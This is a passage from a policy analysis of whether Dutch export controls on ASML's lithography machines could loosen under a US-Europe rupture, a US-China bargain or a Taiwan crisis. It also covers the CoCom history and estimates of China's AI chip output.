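Similar ideas came up in a debate two days after the Greenland question hour (Tweede Kamer, *Buitengewone Europese Raad inzake Amerikaanse importheffingen d.d. 22 januari 2026*, 2026). Felix Klos of the liberal party D66 wanted Europe to have its economic weapons ready, including limits on access to its market. Don Ceder of the ChristenUnie, a small Christian party, asked how Europe could keep other powers dependent on it through "control points". A government letter to the Eerste Kamer had given ASML's expertise as an example. Neither speaker proposed selling more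 to China.

No government is known to have taken up the idea of threatening looser controls. When Dutch ministers planned a meeting in 2025 about ASML's place in the trade war, they feared that Washington would demand more restrictions, according to Techzine's *Dutch government fears ASML will become a weapon in US-China trade war*. In 2026 the Dutch government sent a delegation to lobby against the MATCH Act. Casteels (2026), in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*, takes the lobbying as a sign that the United States has the leverage.

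### What the Dutch might do in a full rupture

If Trump revived the claim to Greenland, imposed the tariffs and began to withdraw American troops from Europe, ASML would want fewer limits on repairs in China, and some Dutch politicians would want better relations with Beijing. In the January debate, Henk Vermeer of the farmers' party BBB said the Netherlands might have to look for a different relationship with China. Klos, whose party now leads the government, said Europe should talk to China but stay firm on human rights. Neither position comes close to a call to supply SMIC.

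If the Netherlands loosened its controls, it would most likely do so quietly. The ministry could approve exports of more spare parts, stop adding tools to its control list and give American investigators less help. None of these steps would need a vote, and the ministry could defend each as a Dutch decision about Dutch exports.

An angrier Dutch government could remove the older immersion machines from the national list within a day or two of the minister signing the order. But new machines would probably still take months to reach China, because ASML already has more orders than it can fill. The German think tank SWP (2026) estimated in January that the EU would need four to six months to retaliate under the Anti-Coercion Instrument, though it could move faster with enough political will.

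The United States could also retaliate more forcefully than the Netherlands could. CEPA's *Dutch Dilemma* reports that in 2019 an American official reminded Dutch diplomats that Washington had the authority to stop exports of the American parts ASML needs. A more recent warning came in June 2026, when an American order cut off users outside the United States from the AI company Anthropic's best models for almost three weeks. Casteels argues that the Dutch have far fewer substitutes for American markets and components than the United States has for Dutch consent.

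Some of these restraints would weaken in a rupture. Threatening to withdraw troops would not work once they had left, and a country that already faces high tariffs has less to fear from new ones. The threat to cut off ASML's supply of light sources would remain, and so would the Dutch government's own reasons for keeping the best machines out of Chinese weapons programmes.

Loosening export controls is also a poor bargaining tool because it is hard to reverse. Unlike a tariff, which can end the day after a deal, a lithography machine shipped to Shanghai will not come back. The Substack writer guywj, in *The Limits of Leverage*, compares using a chokepoint to a bee sting, which works only once. Threatening to loosen controls might be more useful, but only if Washington believed the Dutch would harm their own security to carry out the threat.

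A Europe that trusted the United States less might be stricter with China. After Beijing announced wider rare-earth controls in October 2025, the European Council on Foreign Relations suggested a ban on DUV exports as one possible response, according to Tom's Hardware's *European think tank suggests punitive DUV machine export ban*. ASML also gives Europe some leverage over China, which Europe would lose by selling freely.

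### A bargain in which Washington eases controls

The Trump administration has already eased controls on finished chips. It allowed Nvidia to sell China the H20, which the company had weakened to comply with earlier American rules, and later the more powerful H200. It granted licences for the H200 in May 2026, though Nvidia says they have attracted little interest. H200 sales in China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

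The issue came up again during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, accused Trump of having "negotiated away our export controls". The White House replied that its controls were the most rigorous in modern history and that President Biden had also let critical technology go abroad. Biden did allow Nvidia to sell some chips in China, so disagreement about which exports to allow is not new.

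The known concessions have involved chips, not lithography machines, but ChinaTalk warns that Beijing could also seek concessions on chipmaking tools. China has much to offer in return, such as reliable supplies of rare earths.

### Whether selling chips undermines the case for tool controls

American chip sales to China give the Dutch a good argument against bearing the cost of tool controls. If Nvidia sells computing power directly to China, an American company earns revenue there while the sales ASML gives up do less for security than before. A Dutch minister would also find it harder to tell voters that the controls are essential if Washington treats its own controls as something to bargain with.

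The usual reply is that a chip is used up but a tool goes on producing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the United States sells China 100,000 accelerators, while the Netherlands licenses the export of machines that let Chinese factories make an extra 20,000 equally good ones a year. After three years the machines would have added 60,000 accelerators, fewer than the American sale, but after ten years they would have added 200,000, most of them newer than the American ones. Washington could also stop selling chips the following year, but the Dutch government could not take back machines that had already been delivered.

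The strength of this reply depends on when the decisive advances in AI come. If they come within three years, the 100,000 chips are the greater worry, but in a long competition the machines are. The reply is also somewhat weaker for ASML than for the maker of a simpler tool, because the Dutch could later reduce the output of ASML's machines by refusing to supply parts.

The small size of the H200 trade supports the American argument. If few Chinese companies are buying the chip, the sales have not yet done much to undermine the tool controls. The Dutch complaint about fairness would still be valid, since Washington allowed the sales without knowing they would be so low.

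### What the Dutch would do if Washington eased tool controls

Suppose Beijing offers long-term rare-earth licences in 2027 in return for access to chipmaking tools, and the White House accepts. ASML would welcome the deal, as would American toolmakers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research. The United States could then let its own companies sell etching and deposition tools to SMIC, but it could not license ASML's exports from the Netherlands.

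If the United States eased its controls on chipmaking tools as a concession to China, the Dutch licence would become the last barrier, the reverse of the usual fear that the Netherlands would give way first. Advanced factories need lithography as well as American tools, so a Dutch refusal would make the concession much less valuable to China.

The Dutch might well refuse to sell EUV machines even if Washington dropped its own controls. Their ministers have insisted all year that the Netherlands makes its own decisions about exports. Foreign minister Tom Berendsen repeated this in Beijing on 25 November, according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), published by the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online. But Dutch policy has usually followed Washington's, and a cabinet would find it hard to explain why ASML should lose billions to a policy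 that its main backer had abandoned.

The most likely result is more licences for immersion machines and for servicing. BIS can change its rules in a day, and the Dutch ministry could start approving more applications within weeks. EUV licences would probably take longer, because a sale would be conspicuous and would break with a policy in place since 2019.

Congress is the main obstacle to such a bargain. ChinaTalk compares the MATCH Act to earlier laws that limited what presidents could trade away. The Jackson–Vanik amendment of 1974 denied normal trade terms to the Soviet Union while the White House was seeking better relations. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 preserved arms sales to Taiwan after President Carter withdrew diplomatic recognition. Such laws can also help negotiators. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the economic talks with China, thanked Congress for another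 bill because it let negotiators refer Chinese complaints to the legislature.

Even with the MATCH Act in force, a US president could enforce it leniently, and the Dutch could follow by quietly approving more repairs.

### A blockade of Taiwan or a war over it

Taiwan makes around 90% of the world's most advanced chips, mostly at TSMC. China claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force. It could invade, or blockade the island by stopping ships and aircraft. Either could let China capture EUV machines without an export licence.

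ASML and TSMC reportedly have a plan to disable TSMC's EUV machines if China invades Taiwan. In May 2024, Bloomberg cited anonymous sources who said that ASML had assured the Dutch government it could shut the machines down remotely. The same report, which Bangkok Post ran as *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*, said the Netherlands had also simulated an invasion. TNW (2024) explains that the shutdown would reportedly work through the software updates the machines need during maintenance. ASML declined to comment. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, had hinted at something similar in a CNN interview, saying that an invasion would leave the company's factories "non-operable".

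China would struggle to use the machines even if the remote shutdown failed. Bloomberg's sources said EUV machines quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts. TSMC does some routine maintenance itself, so its engineers might keep a few machines running for a while if they stayed and cooperated.

Even if a remote shutdown stopped a machine from printing chips, Chinese engineers could still take it apart and copy the mirrors, stages and light source, as they have reportedly done with parts from older machines. The reports also cover only EUV machines, so they are not evidence that ASML could switch off the immersion machines in Taiwan or those already in mainland China.

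### Whether a Taiwan crisis would loosen Dutch controls

If China invaded Taiwan, the Dutch government would almost certainly tighten its controls at first. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the EU restricted exports of chips and other advanced technology to Russia within days. EU sanctions need the agreement of all 27 members, and some would hesitate to cut trade with China. But the Dutch government could stop ASML's licensed exports to China, including spare parts, in a day without their agreement.

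Beijing would want the opposite, and it could offer rare earths to countries that stayed neutral. European carmakers might support a compromise if their factories were about to stop. A blockade would test the Dutch more than an invasion would, because China could present it as a series of customs inspections and avoid firing on anyone. European governments might then spend weeks arguing about how to respond, while ASML's engineers kept working in Chinese factories. This would delay tighter controls more than it would loosen existing ones, but China would still benefit.

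The commercial pressure could grow later. TSMC is ASML's largest customer. If its factories stopped, the current shortage of ASML's machines could turn into a surplus, and China would look like a much more important buyer. But the United States, Japan and Europe would urgently want to replace the lost factories, so they might buy the spare machines. The Dutch would be more likely to loosen their controls after the crisis than during it, as part of a settlement, perhaps in exchange for a Chinese withdrawal.

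A war over Taiwan would damage the denial strategy even if Dutch controls held. As an invented example, suppose the United States and its allies get 100 units of advanced chips a year, 90 of them from Taiwan, while China makes 5. Losing Taiwan would cut their supply from 20 times China's output to twice its output, even if China gained no chipmaking machines. China would also lose its imports from Taiwan, but it has spent years preparing to do without them.

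### Comparing the three crises

The percentages below are rough judgements, not model outputs, and cover the five years to the end of 2031. "Rupture" means lasting American tariffs on Europe together with a serious weakening of NATO. "Bargain" means that Washington substantially eases its controls on chipmaking tools. Easing controls on chips alone doesn't count, because Washington has already done that.

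| | Rupture | Bargain | Taiwan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of the crisis | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Chance that it loosens Dutch controls | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Chance of both | 6% | 12% | 1% |
| Likeliest form | More servicing, weaker enforcement | More licences for immersion machines and servicing | Concessions in a later settlement |
| Time needed | Weeks for parts, months for machines | Weeks to months | A year or more |
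| Damage from the Dutch change | Moderate | Large | Small at first |

A bargain seems the most dangerous of the three for Dutch controls because it would also end American efforts to block ASML's sales. In a rupture, Washington would still want to stop those sales and could use its control over parts and its legal claims to block many of them. After a bargain, neither government would have much reason to refuse sales, and Chinese factories could buy American etching and deposition tools to use alongside the new lithography machines.

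These estimates could easily be wrong. Someone who thinks the MATCH Act will tightly constrain the president might put the chance of a bargain at 5%, which would make a rupture the larger risk. Someone who takes Dutch talk of sovereignty more seriously might halve the chance that The Hague would follow Washington. It is harder to see why an attack on Taiwan would lead the Dutch to sell more to China in the first few months.

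One crisis could also change the outcome of another. If the United States had recently imposed tariffs over Greenland, European governments would be slower to join it in punishing China over Taiwan. If it had just sold China chipmaking tools, it would have trouble persuading the Dutch to cut off repairs when a blockade of Taiwan began.

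## Japan, Germany and the problem of holding a coalition together

The effect of any Dutch decision in a crisis will depend partly on other countries that make chip tools. If a Japanese company sells China a machine that ASML is barred from selling there, the Netherlands loses the revenue and China still gets the machine. Such replacement sales are called backfilling. Governments can prevent backfilling by adopting the same controls, but each then has a reason to cheat.

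### Why joint controls are hard to keep

A country that refuses to sell bears the whole cost, while all its allies share the benefit. Economists call this a collective-action problem.

Suppose countries A and B both make a machine that China wants. A country that sells alone makes a profit of 4, and if both sell, each makes 2. Once China has the machines, A and B each lose security worth 3, no matter who sold them.

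| | B refuses to sell | B sells |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A refuses to sell | A 0, B 0 | A −3, B +1 |
| A sells | A +1, B −3 | A −1, B −1 |

If B refuses, A does better by selling. If B sells, A still does better by selling, because it loses 1 instead of 3. B faces the same choice, so both sell and both lose 1, although neither would have lost anything if both had refused.

The United States could pay each country to refuse to sell. If each country were sure that the other would refuse, a payment of 1.5 would be enough, because selling alone brings only 1. A country that expected the other to sell would want more than 2. A penalty for selling would have to be just as large, but a penalty that worked would cost the United States nothing, because no country would sell and incur it.

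A shared view of the threat also helps. If both countries value the lost security at 5, a country that sells alone ends up at −1, so each would rather refuse as long as the other does. But if B sells, the security is already lost, and A can cut its loss from 5 to 3 by selling too. Even countries that agree about China therefore need some way to check on each other.

Compliance with controls on chip tools is difficult to check. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* says that the United States reached its 2023 understanding with the Netherlands and Japan partly by respecting their wish for secrecy, and that some Dutch changes might never be published. Officials can tell each other privately which exports they have refused, but companies and parliaments cannot check this, so they may suspect that a foreign rival is still selling.

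### Who could replace Dutch sales and who could block them

In the example, A and B make the same machine, but many of the allies' companies make different products that a chip factory needs in combination, or parts for each other's machines. A rival can undo a Dutch refusal by selling its own machine, while a supplier of an essential part may be able to block a sale the Dutch have approved.

| Country | Could it replace Dutch sales? | Could it block them? |
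| --- | --- | --- |
| Japan | Dry DUV, and immersion DUV in small numbers, but not EUV | Partly, through lasers, photoresist and the machines that apply it |
| Germany | No | In practice yes, through Zeiss optics and, for EUV, Trumpf lasers |
| South Korea | No, though it makes some other tools | Hardly |

Japan matters most after the Netherlands. Its 2023 controls require licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, including immersion machines. If Japan dropped those controls while the Dutch kept theirs, Nikon could sell China more immersion machines, but it makes too few to replace ASML quickly. The danger of Japanese companies filling orders that others must refuse is greater in etching and deposition, where Tokyo Electron competes directly with American companies.

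Japan could also make a Dutch concession less useful to China. Tokyo Electron is the main maker of the machines that coat wafers with photoresist and develop the printed image, and a new lithography machine needs one beside it. But a Chinese factory might already have coating machines, and if Japan held back Gigaphoton's lasers, ASML could use Cymer's instead. Withholding photoresist would have a wider effect, because Chinese firms make so little of the kind that immersion machines use. Japan has been reluctant to go that far. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) reports that Japan resisted an American request to extend its controls to chemicals.

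ASML cannot build its machines without optics from Zeiss, a German company, though Germany makes no rival machines itself. EUV machines also need a powerful laser from Trumpf, another German company, to make their light. If both companies stopped deliveries, ASML would soon have no EUV machines to sell.

The German government would find it hard to use export controls to block a Dutch sale to China. German parts sent to ASML in Veldhoven stay inside the EU and generally need no export licence. The EU's Dual-Use Regulation lets a member state require a licence for some goods that will later leave the EU, but not if a company in another member state will substantially process them first, which presumably includes building a mirror into a lithography machine. Germany has clearer authority over spare parts shipped straight to China. It could also informally press Zeiss and Trumpf to withhold parts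 from ASML, but stopping all deliveries would hurt ASML's other customers as well.

South Korea has no company that makes comparable lithography machines, but its toolmakers could replace some foreign equipment used in other steps of chipmaking. South Korea had passed no chip export controls of its own when Lind and Mastanduno wrote in 2025. Samsung and SK Hynix have large factories in China, and the Biden administration gave them waivers so they could keep supplying those factories with equipment below the most advanced level. In effect, the waivers were a concession that kept South Korea on friendly terms but weakened the embargo.

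The Dutch government has less reason than Japan's to fear that stopping repairs of chipmaking machines in China on its own would be pointless, though ASML would still lose money. Chinese toolmakers could fill much of the gap if Japan alone stopped repairing Tokyo Electron's machines, but nobody could easily take over from ASML.

### Chinese pressure on Japan

Japan has been under heavy Chinese pressure since November 2025, when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that Japanese forces could intervene if China attacked Taiwan. China began an anti-dumping investigation into dichlorosilane, a chemical used to put thin films on chips, and restricted exports of goods with military uses to some Japanese companies.

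In June 2026 China tightened controls on dual-use exports to 40 more Japanese organisations. It banned the exports to 20 and put the other 20 on a watch list that brings closer checks, according to China Daily's *China tightens dual-use export controls on Japanese entities* (2026). The commerce ministry said it wanted to curb Japan's remilitarisation and nuclear ambitions.

China imposed the first penalties from the investigation in September. *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports* (Chan and Yamaguchi, 2026) reports that, until the final ruling, Chinese importers of Japanese dichlorosilane must pay customs a deposit of up to 99.2% of a shipment's value. Japan is the leading producer of the ultrapure grade that chipmakers use, so the measure could also hurt Chinese factories. The Japanese government protested and promised to "respond appropriately".

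Japan seems to have neither loosened nor tightened its chip tool controls during a year of Chinese pressure. No loosening is publicly known, and in June 2026 ChinaTalk still described Tokyo Electron as free to service advanced Chinese factories. However, China's stated complaints are about Taiwan and Japanese rearmament. As in the Nexperia dispute, China has not publicly offered to lift its measures in return for chip tools, so nobody knows how Japan would respond to such an offer.

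The pressure might make Japan more willing to cooperate with the United States by giving Japanese voters and officials a reason to see China as dangerous. But it also shows Japanese companies what they could lose if Tokyo added new controls. China had already threatened in 2024 to retaliate if Japan did so, and Toyota worried about being caught up in the dispute.

### How CoCom held together and how it leaked

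The United States and its allies ran joint export controls for most of the Cold War through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. It met in Paris from 1950 and eventually had 17 members, including Japan and almost all of NATO. The members agreed on lists of goods to keep from the Soviet bloc, and a government that wanted to sell a listed item usually had to ask the others, any of which could block the sale. *Economic Containment*, a history of CoCom by the political scientist Michael Mastanduno, examines how its members managed to cooperate.

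CoCom had very little power of its own. It rested on an informal agreement instead of a treaty, and it could not punish a member that broke the rules. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) reports that in the 1980s CoCom had about a dozen permanent staff and an annual budget of roughly $500,000.

Under the Battle Act of 1951, the United States could cut off aid to countries that let strategic goods go to the Soviet bloc, and western Europe badly needed the money at the time. The Korean War also made the danger seem urgent. After the war, the allies wanted more trade, and CoCom loosened its controls in 1954, 1957 and 1958, while American controls stayed much the same, as Mastanduno recounts in *Searching for Security in a Global Economy* (1991). The United States also made confidential arrangements with Sweden and Switzerland, which were outside CoCom and could have supplied the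 goods its members withheld.

A case from 1976 shows how backfilling undermined trust. The Cyril Bath Company, an American toolmaker, wanted to sell the Soviet Union ten metal-shaping presses. The US government refused because the presses could help the Soviet aircraft industry, then changed its mind on learning that the Soviets could get similar ones from France. French firms had exported theirs without asking CoCom, but France never admitted this, so CoCom turned down the American request. Cyril Bath lost the order even though it had followed the rules, and the Soviet Union still got its presses.

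### The Toshiba–Kongsberg case

The most famous leak began with a spy ring in the US Navy, which told the Soviet Union that the Americans were tracking its submarines by the noise of their propellers. Soviet buyers then looked for machines that could cut smoother, quieter blades. In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics group, agreed to sell them four large milling machines that could move a cutting tool along nine axes at once. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied the computers that guided the machines.

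CoCom rules banned the sale. The companies told their governments that the machines had only two axes and were going to a civilian plant in Leningrad, and the Japanese trade ministry did not check. An employee of a Japanese trading firm involved in the deal reportedly exposed it in a letter to CoCom in 1985. The public heard about it in 1987, six years after the contracts.

One Pentagon official estimated that the sale advanced Soviet propellers by seven to ten years and would cost the United States $25–30 billion to counter. The figures are doubtful, since Soviet engineers had also made progress on their own and Japan disputed the damage. The leak involved more than two companies. *The Return of Export Controls* (Bown, 2023) reports that Kongsberg had been working with toolmakers in France, West Germany, Italy and Britain since the early 1970s to sell the Soviets potentially dangerous equipment.

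Members of Congress reacted by smashing Toshiba radios with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. In 1988, Congress barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm from the American market for three years. Norway closed the trading arm and drafted a stricter export law. Japan was slower to admit what had happened, and its courts eventually fined Toshiba Machine only $15,000.

Japan's reforms went much further than the fine. Its export law had allowed controls only for economic reasons, and a Tokyo court had ruled in 1969 that the government could not use the law to enforce CoCom's lists. Parliament added international security as a ground for controls in 1987 and raised the maximum prison sentence from three years to five. The trade ministry increased its licensing and strategic trade staff from 40 to 103 in about a year. Almost 2,200 companies also set up programmes to check their own exports,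 according to the Washington firm Nomos Corporation.

A similar leak today would more likely involve spare parts or a false description of a factory than a secret change in Dutch policy. The case gives some hope that an ally can repair its controls quickly after a scandal, but the machines had already been in Leningrad for years, and Japan acted under the threat of losing sales in the United States, its most important market.

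### Why China is a harder target

CoCom did some good, though historians disagree about how much. Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Lind and Mastanduno argue that Soviet industry's inability to make good use of foreign technology mattered more, and that China uses such technology much better.

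They also think today's coalition will be harder to hold together than CoCom was. The Soviet Union threatened western Europe directly, but the Netherlands and Germany face no such threat from China. Trade with the Soviet bloc never exceeded about 10% of CoCom countries' total trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. CoCom's decisions also applied to all members at once, while the United States now negotiates with one government after another, and Chinese companies stockpile machines during the talks.

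These are good reasons to doubt that the allies will keep up a broad embargo, but they apply less to lithography. CoCom had to control computers, machine tools and telephone equipment made by many companies in many countries, and dozens of firms outside the group could make substitutes. Only one company makes EUV machines, and the countries that supply their most important parts are all American allies. The allies can therefore disagree a good deal over other tools without China getting an EUV machine.

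Joint controls could also speed up China's development of substitutes. However, CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* finds that China made its greatest progress in sectors with no export controls, and that the difficulty of a technology predicts China's progress better than the controls do.

### Cooperative remedies

The MATCH Act would deal with these problems by compulsion. The table compares four ways that rely more on consent.

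| Remedy | Main benefit | Main cost | Support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A new regime like CoCom | Common rules that start on the same day | Less national freedom, and open discrimination against China | Some commentators, but no known government sponsor |
| Licensing by the EU | China or the United States could not single out one country | Slower decisions and a loss of Dutch control | The Commission wants closer coordination |
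| Compensation | Less reason to resist or cheat | About €3 billion a year for an ASML servicing ban | The MATCH Act's Senate sponsors favour "positive incentives" |
| Pax Silica | Regular contact between the main suppliers | Very little | The United States, Japan, South Korea, Germany, the Netherlands and others |

A new regime could cover most of the important tools with just four members, the United States, the Netherlands, Japan and Germany, and South Korea could join later. Its most useful rule would be a common starting date, so that China could no longer spend months buying from whichever country acts last. A binding treaty, which some commentators want, would ask more of the allies than CoCom did. CoCom stayed informal because several governments wanted to play down their discrimination against the Soviet bloc, and Japan avoids naming China in its controls for much the same reason.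 If the group decided by consensus, a single reluctant member could block new controls.

The EU already decides that the best ASML machines need a licence. If it also decided who gets a licence, China would have to punish the whole EU for a refusal, and a Dutch minister could not quietly approve a few more machines during a dispute. But governments that know less about lithography would gain a say, and some of them want Chinese investment. The Dutch government is also unlikely to give the EU these decisions, since it will not let the United States make them. Common guidelines for judging applications would be easier to agree on, but they would offer less protection against pressure.

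Compensation would address the complaint that the Netherlands pays for a policy that mainly benefits the United States. ASML's finance chief expects that a servicing ban would cut operating income by 16–17%. If profit after tax fell by the same percentage, and all of 2026 were as profitable as the third quarter, ASML would lose about €3 billion a year. Taxpayers might object to paying this to one of Europe's richest companies, especially while it has more orders than it can fill. Tokyo Electron would ask for money too, and both companies would have a reason to exaggerate their losses. The United States could more easily offer the Dutch government something else, such as lower tariffs on European machines.

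The United States announced Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply of materials and technology for AI, with Japan and South Korea among the early members (Science|Business, *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China*). The Netherlands, Germany and the EU joined in June 2026 (Stratfor, *EU, U.S., China*, 2026). Sjoerdsma signed for the Netherlands in Washington and presented membership as a way to strengthen supply chains and create Dutch jobs (Government of the Netherlands, *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance and boosts cooperation on AI*, 2026).

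Joining Pax Silica commits a country to little. The Asia Business Daily's *Despite ASML Dispute, Netherlands Joins U.S. AI Alliance 'Pax Silica'* describes the group as consultative, and the technology site Doolpa, in *Norway Becomes 15th 'Pax Silica' Member* (2026), calls its declaration non-binding. Dutch membership therefore gives ASML no assurance that Nikon will hold back, and it did not stop Congress from pursuing the MATCH Act. The group also includes countries such as Qatar and the Philippines, which make no lithography machines and have no obvious place in talks about servicing them.

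A smaller group of members could still use its meetings to agree on servicing. If the Dutch and Japanese governments stopped repairs at advanced Chinese factories on the same day, neither could accuse the other of profiting from a delay, and American toolmakers would lose one of their main complaints. But neither government has publicly supported such a ban.

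## What looser Dutch controls would do to China's chip output

If the Dutch loosened their controls, Chinese chipmakers would get more lithography machines or maintain their current ones better. The fragility argument holds only if those machines would also produce enough additional chips to defeat American policy. That depends on how many chips a machine can make, what else Chinese factories lack, and how long each change would take to affect output.

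### What one immersion machine can make

A factory's output follows from a simple chain:

machines × wafer passes a year ÷ passes per finished wafer × chips per wafer × yield = good chips a year

A 7 nm wafer makes many trips, or passes, through lithography machines, partly because of multi-patterning. Suppose an immersion machine prints 275 wafers an hour and works 60% of the time. It then makes about 1.45 million passes a year (275 × 8,760 hours × 0.6). If each finished wafer needs 35 immersion passes, the machine can support about 41,000 finished wafers a year.

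The number of passes is the least certain of these inputs. James cites a comparison in which a 7 nm process without EUV needs about 19 multi-patterning masks up to the second layer of wiring, while a process that uses some EUV needs about 10. Other layers also need immersion passes, so 19 is a minimum, and 35 is a guess that allows for those layers.

Huawei's main AI chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, contains two processor dies of about 400 mm² each, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. A standard 300 mm wafer has room for about 143 such dies. James also reports a SemiAnalysis estimate that SMIC's 7 nm process has a defect density of about 0.14, presumably per square centimetre. If defects fall at random, e^(−0.14 × 4), or 57%, of the 4 cm² dies have none. That leaves about 82 good dies, enough for 41 chips. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of Huawei's earlier chips survived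 packaging, and at that rate each wafer gives about 33 finished chips.

On these assumptions, one immersion machine could print enough dies for 1.35 million Ascend 950s a year. The table shows the result of changing one input at a time.

| Change | Wafers a year | Finished chips a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41,000 | 1.35 million |
| 330 wafers an hour, the speed of ASML's current flagship | 50,000 | 1.6 million |
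| Machine works 40% of the time | 28,000 | 0.9 million |
| 19 passes per wafer | 76,000 | 2.5 million |
| 50 passes per wafer | 29,000 | 0.9 million |
| Defect density of 0.26 | 41,000 | 0.8 million |
| Two 665 mm² dies per chip, as in Huawei's older Ascend 910C | 41,000 | 0.5 million |

The higher defect density comes from an example in which Epoch AI assumes that 70% of Huawei's small phone chips work. The last two rows help explain why Huawei made the dies in the 950 smaller. A larger die is more likely to contain a defect, and fewer fit on a wafer.

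Real factories produce less than the chain implies because they reprint some wafers, keep critical layers on a single machine and set aside time for developing new processes. Halving the first row gives a safer working figure of 20,000 wafers, or about 660,000 chips, per machine per year. To reach even that figure, a factory needs enough etching, deposition and measuring tools to keep up with the machine.

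### How many machines China has

Published counts of ASML's machines in China range from about 300 to 1,400, mostly because they cover different equipment. The high figure comes from TMTPost's *ASML Has Installed 1,400 Lithography and Metrology Machines in China* (2023), which drew on an interview with ASML's China president, Shen Bo. That count includes dry lithography machines, many of them suited only to older chips, and measuring equipment.

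A figure of 600 DUV machines for China also circulated at the time, but 600 was the number ASML hoped to be able to build each year for the whole world. Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025* (2023) published the mistaken figure and later added a correction from ASML.

IO+ gives the low figure, "over 300", without a source, but it is plausible as a count of immersion machines. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that China bought 26% of the immersion machines ASML sold in 2022, 45% in 2023 and 70% in 2024. ASML shipped 131 worldwide in 2025, according to HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift*. If it shipped about 130 in each of the three earlier years, China bought roughly 34, 59 and 91, or 184 in all. ASML may have shipped fewer in 2022, which would lower the total a little. Purchases in 2025 and before 2022,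 including those by foreign-owned factories in China, could easily bring the fleet to 300.

This also casts doubt on AI Futures Project's figure of about 180 DUV machines imported by China between 2021 and 2024. The figure is close to the estimate for immersion machines alone, but it is too low for all DUV machines because China also bought 64% of ASML's dry machines in 2024. Purchases also grew quickly over the period, so the average of 45 a year understates the recent rate. At the 2024 rate, China could import more than 80 immersion machines during an 11-month delay in new controls, about twice as many as the average implies.

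Estimates of China's advanced production also vary. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) puts SMIC's capacity for chips of 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. The newspaper Nikkei reported fewer than 20,000 for all of China, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). Nikkei may have counted actual output, which would be lower than capacity if factories were still installing tools or running them slowly.

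At 20,000 wafers per machine per year, about 12 immersion machines are enough to produce Nikkei's figure, and 27 are enough for SMIC's estimated capacity at the end of 2025. Most of China's 300 or so machines must therefore be in storage or making memory and older chips. CXMT and YMTC alone have reportedly stockpiled enough for three years of expansion. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer two years after it had bought almost none.

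China could in principle move some of these machines to advanced production. But many can't line up a chip's layers as accurately as a 7 nm line needs, and a machine has to be realigned after it is moved. The owners also have profitable uses for them.

### What limits Chinese AI chips now

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. To compare them with Nvidia's, it converts each chip's calculating speed into H100-equivalents, named after an accelerator Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's Ascend 950 is about half as fast as an H100. Huawei's output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

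The US government's estimate for 2025 was much lower. It expected Huawei to make no more than 200,000 AI chips. Patel and colleagues considered this badly wrong, partly because Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. A count of chips made entirely in China would be much smaller than Huawei's total shipments.

Huawei's 2026 AI chips would take at most about 67,000 wafers at the defect density James reports, and three or four immersion machines could print that many. Six or seven would be enough even if yields were much worse. Lithography therefore does not seem to be limiting Huawei's AI chip production this year.

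Epoch AI and Patel and colleagues both identify high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the main limit on China's chip output. Chinese firms had accumulated about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM by the end of 2024, including 11.4 million directly from Samsung. Samsung shipped 7 million of those in the month between the announcement of American controls and when they took effect. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, after which Huawei must rely on smuggling and on Chinese memory makers, mainly CXMT.

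China's requests to Washington also fit the production figures. According to Patel and colleagues, Chinese negotiators asked in 2025 for looser controls on HBM but not on lithography machines. However, they might have left out lithography because they expected a refusal, or because China could still buy useful machines from ASML.

Huawei has partly designed around the HBM shortage. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei could not make even a million AI chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They estimated that Chinese HBM could support 250,000 to 300,000 chips, close to Epoch AI's later figure of 240,000. But half of Huawei's 2026 output is a version of the Ascend 950 that probably uses a cheaper and slower kind of memory. This version suits the stage at which a model processes a user's question, which takes a lot of calculation but moves relatively little data.

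Slow production and competition for wafers also hold back Huawei's output. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend chip takes about eight months from the start of production to final packaging, compared with about three for a similar chip at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware. Huawei has to share SMIC's wafers with other designers. One of them, Cambricon, wants to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, Tom's Hardware reports.

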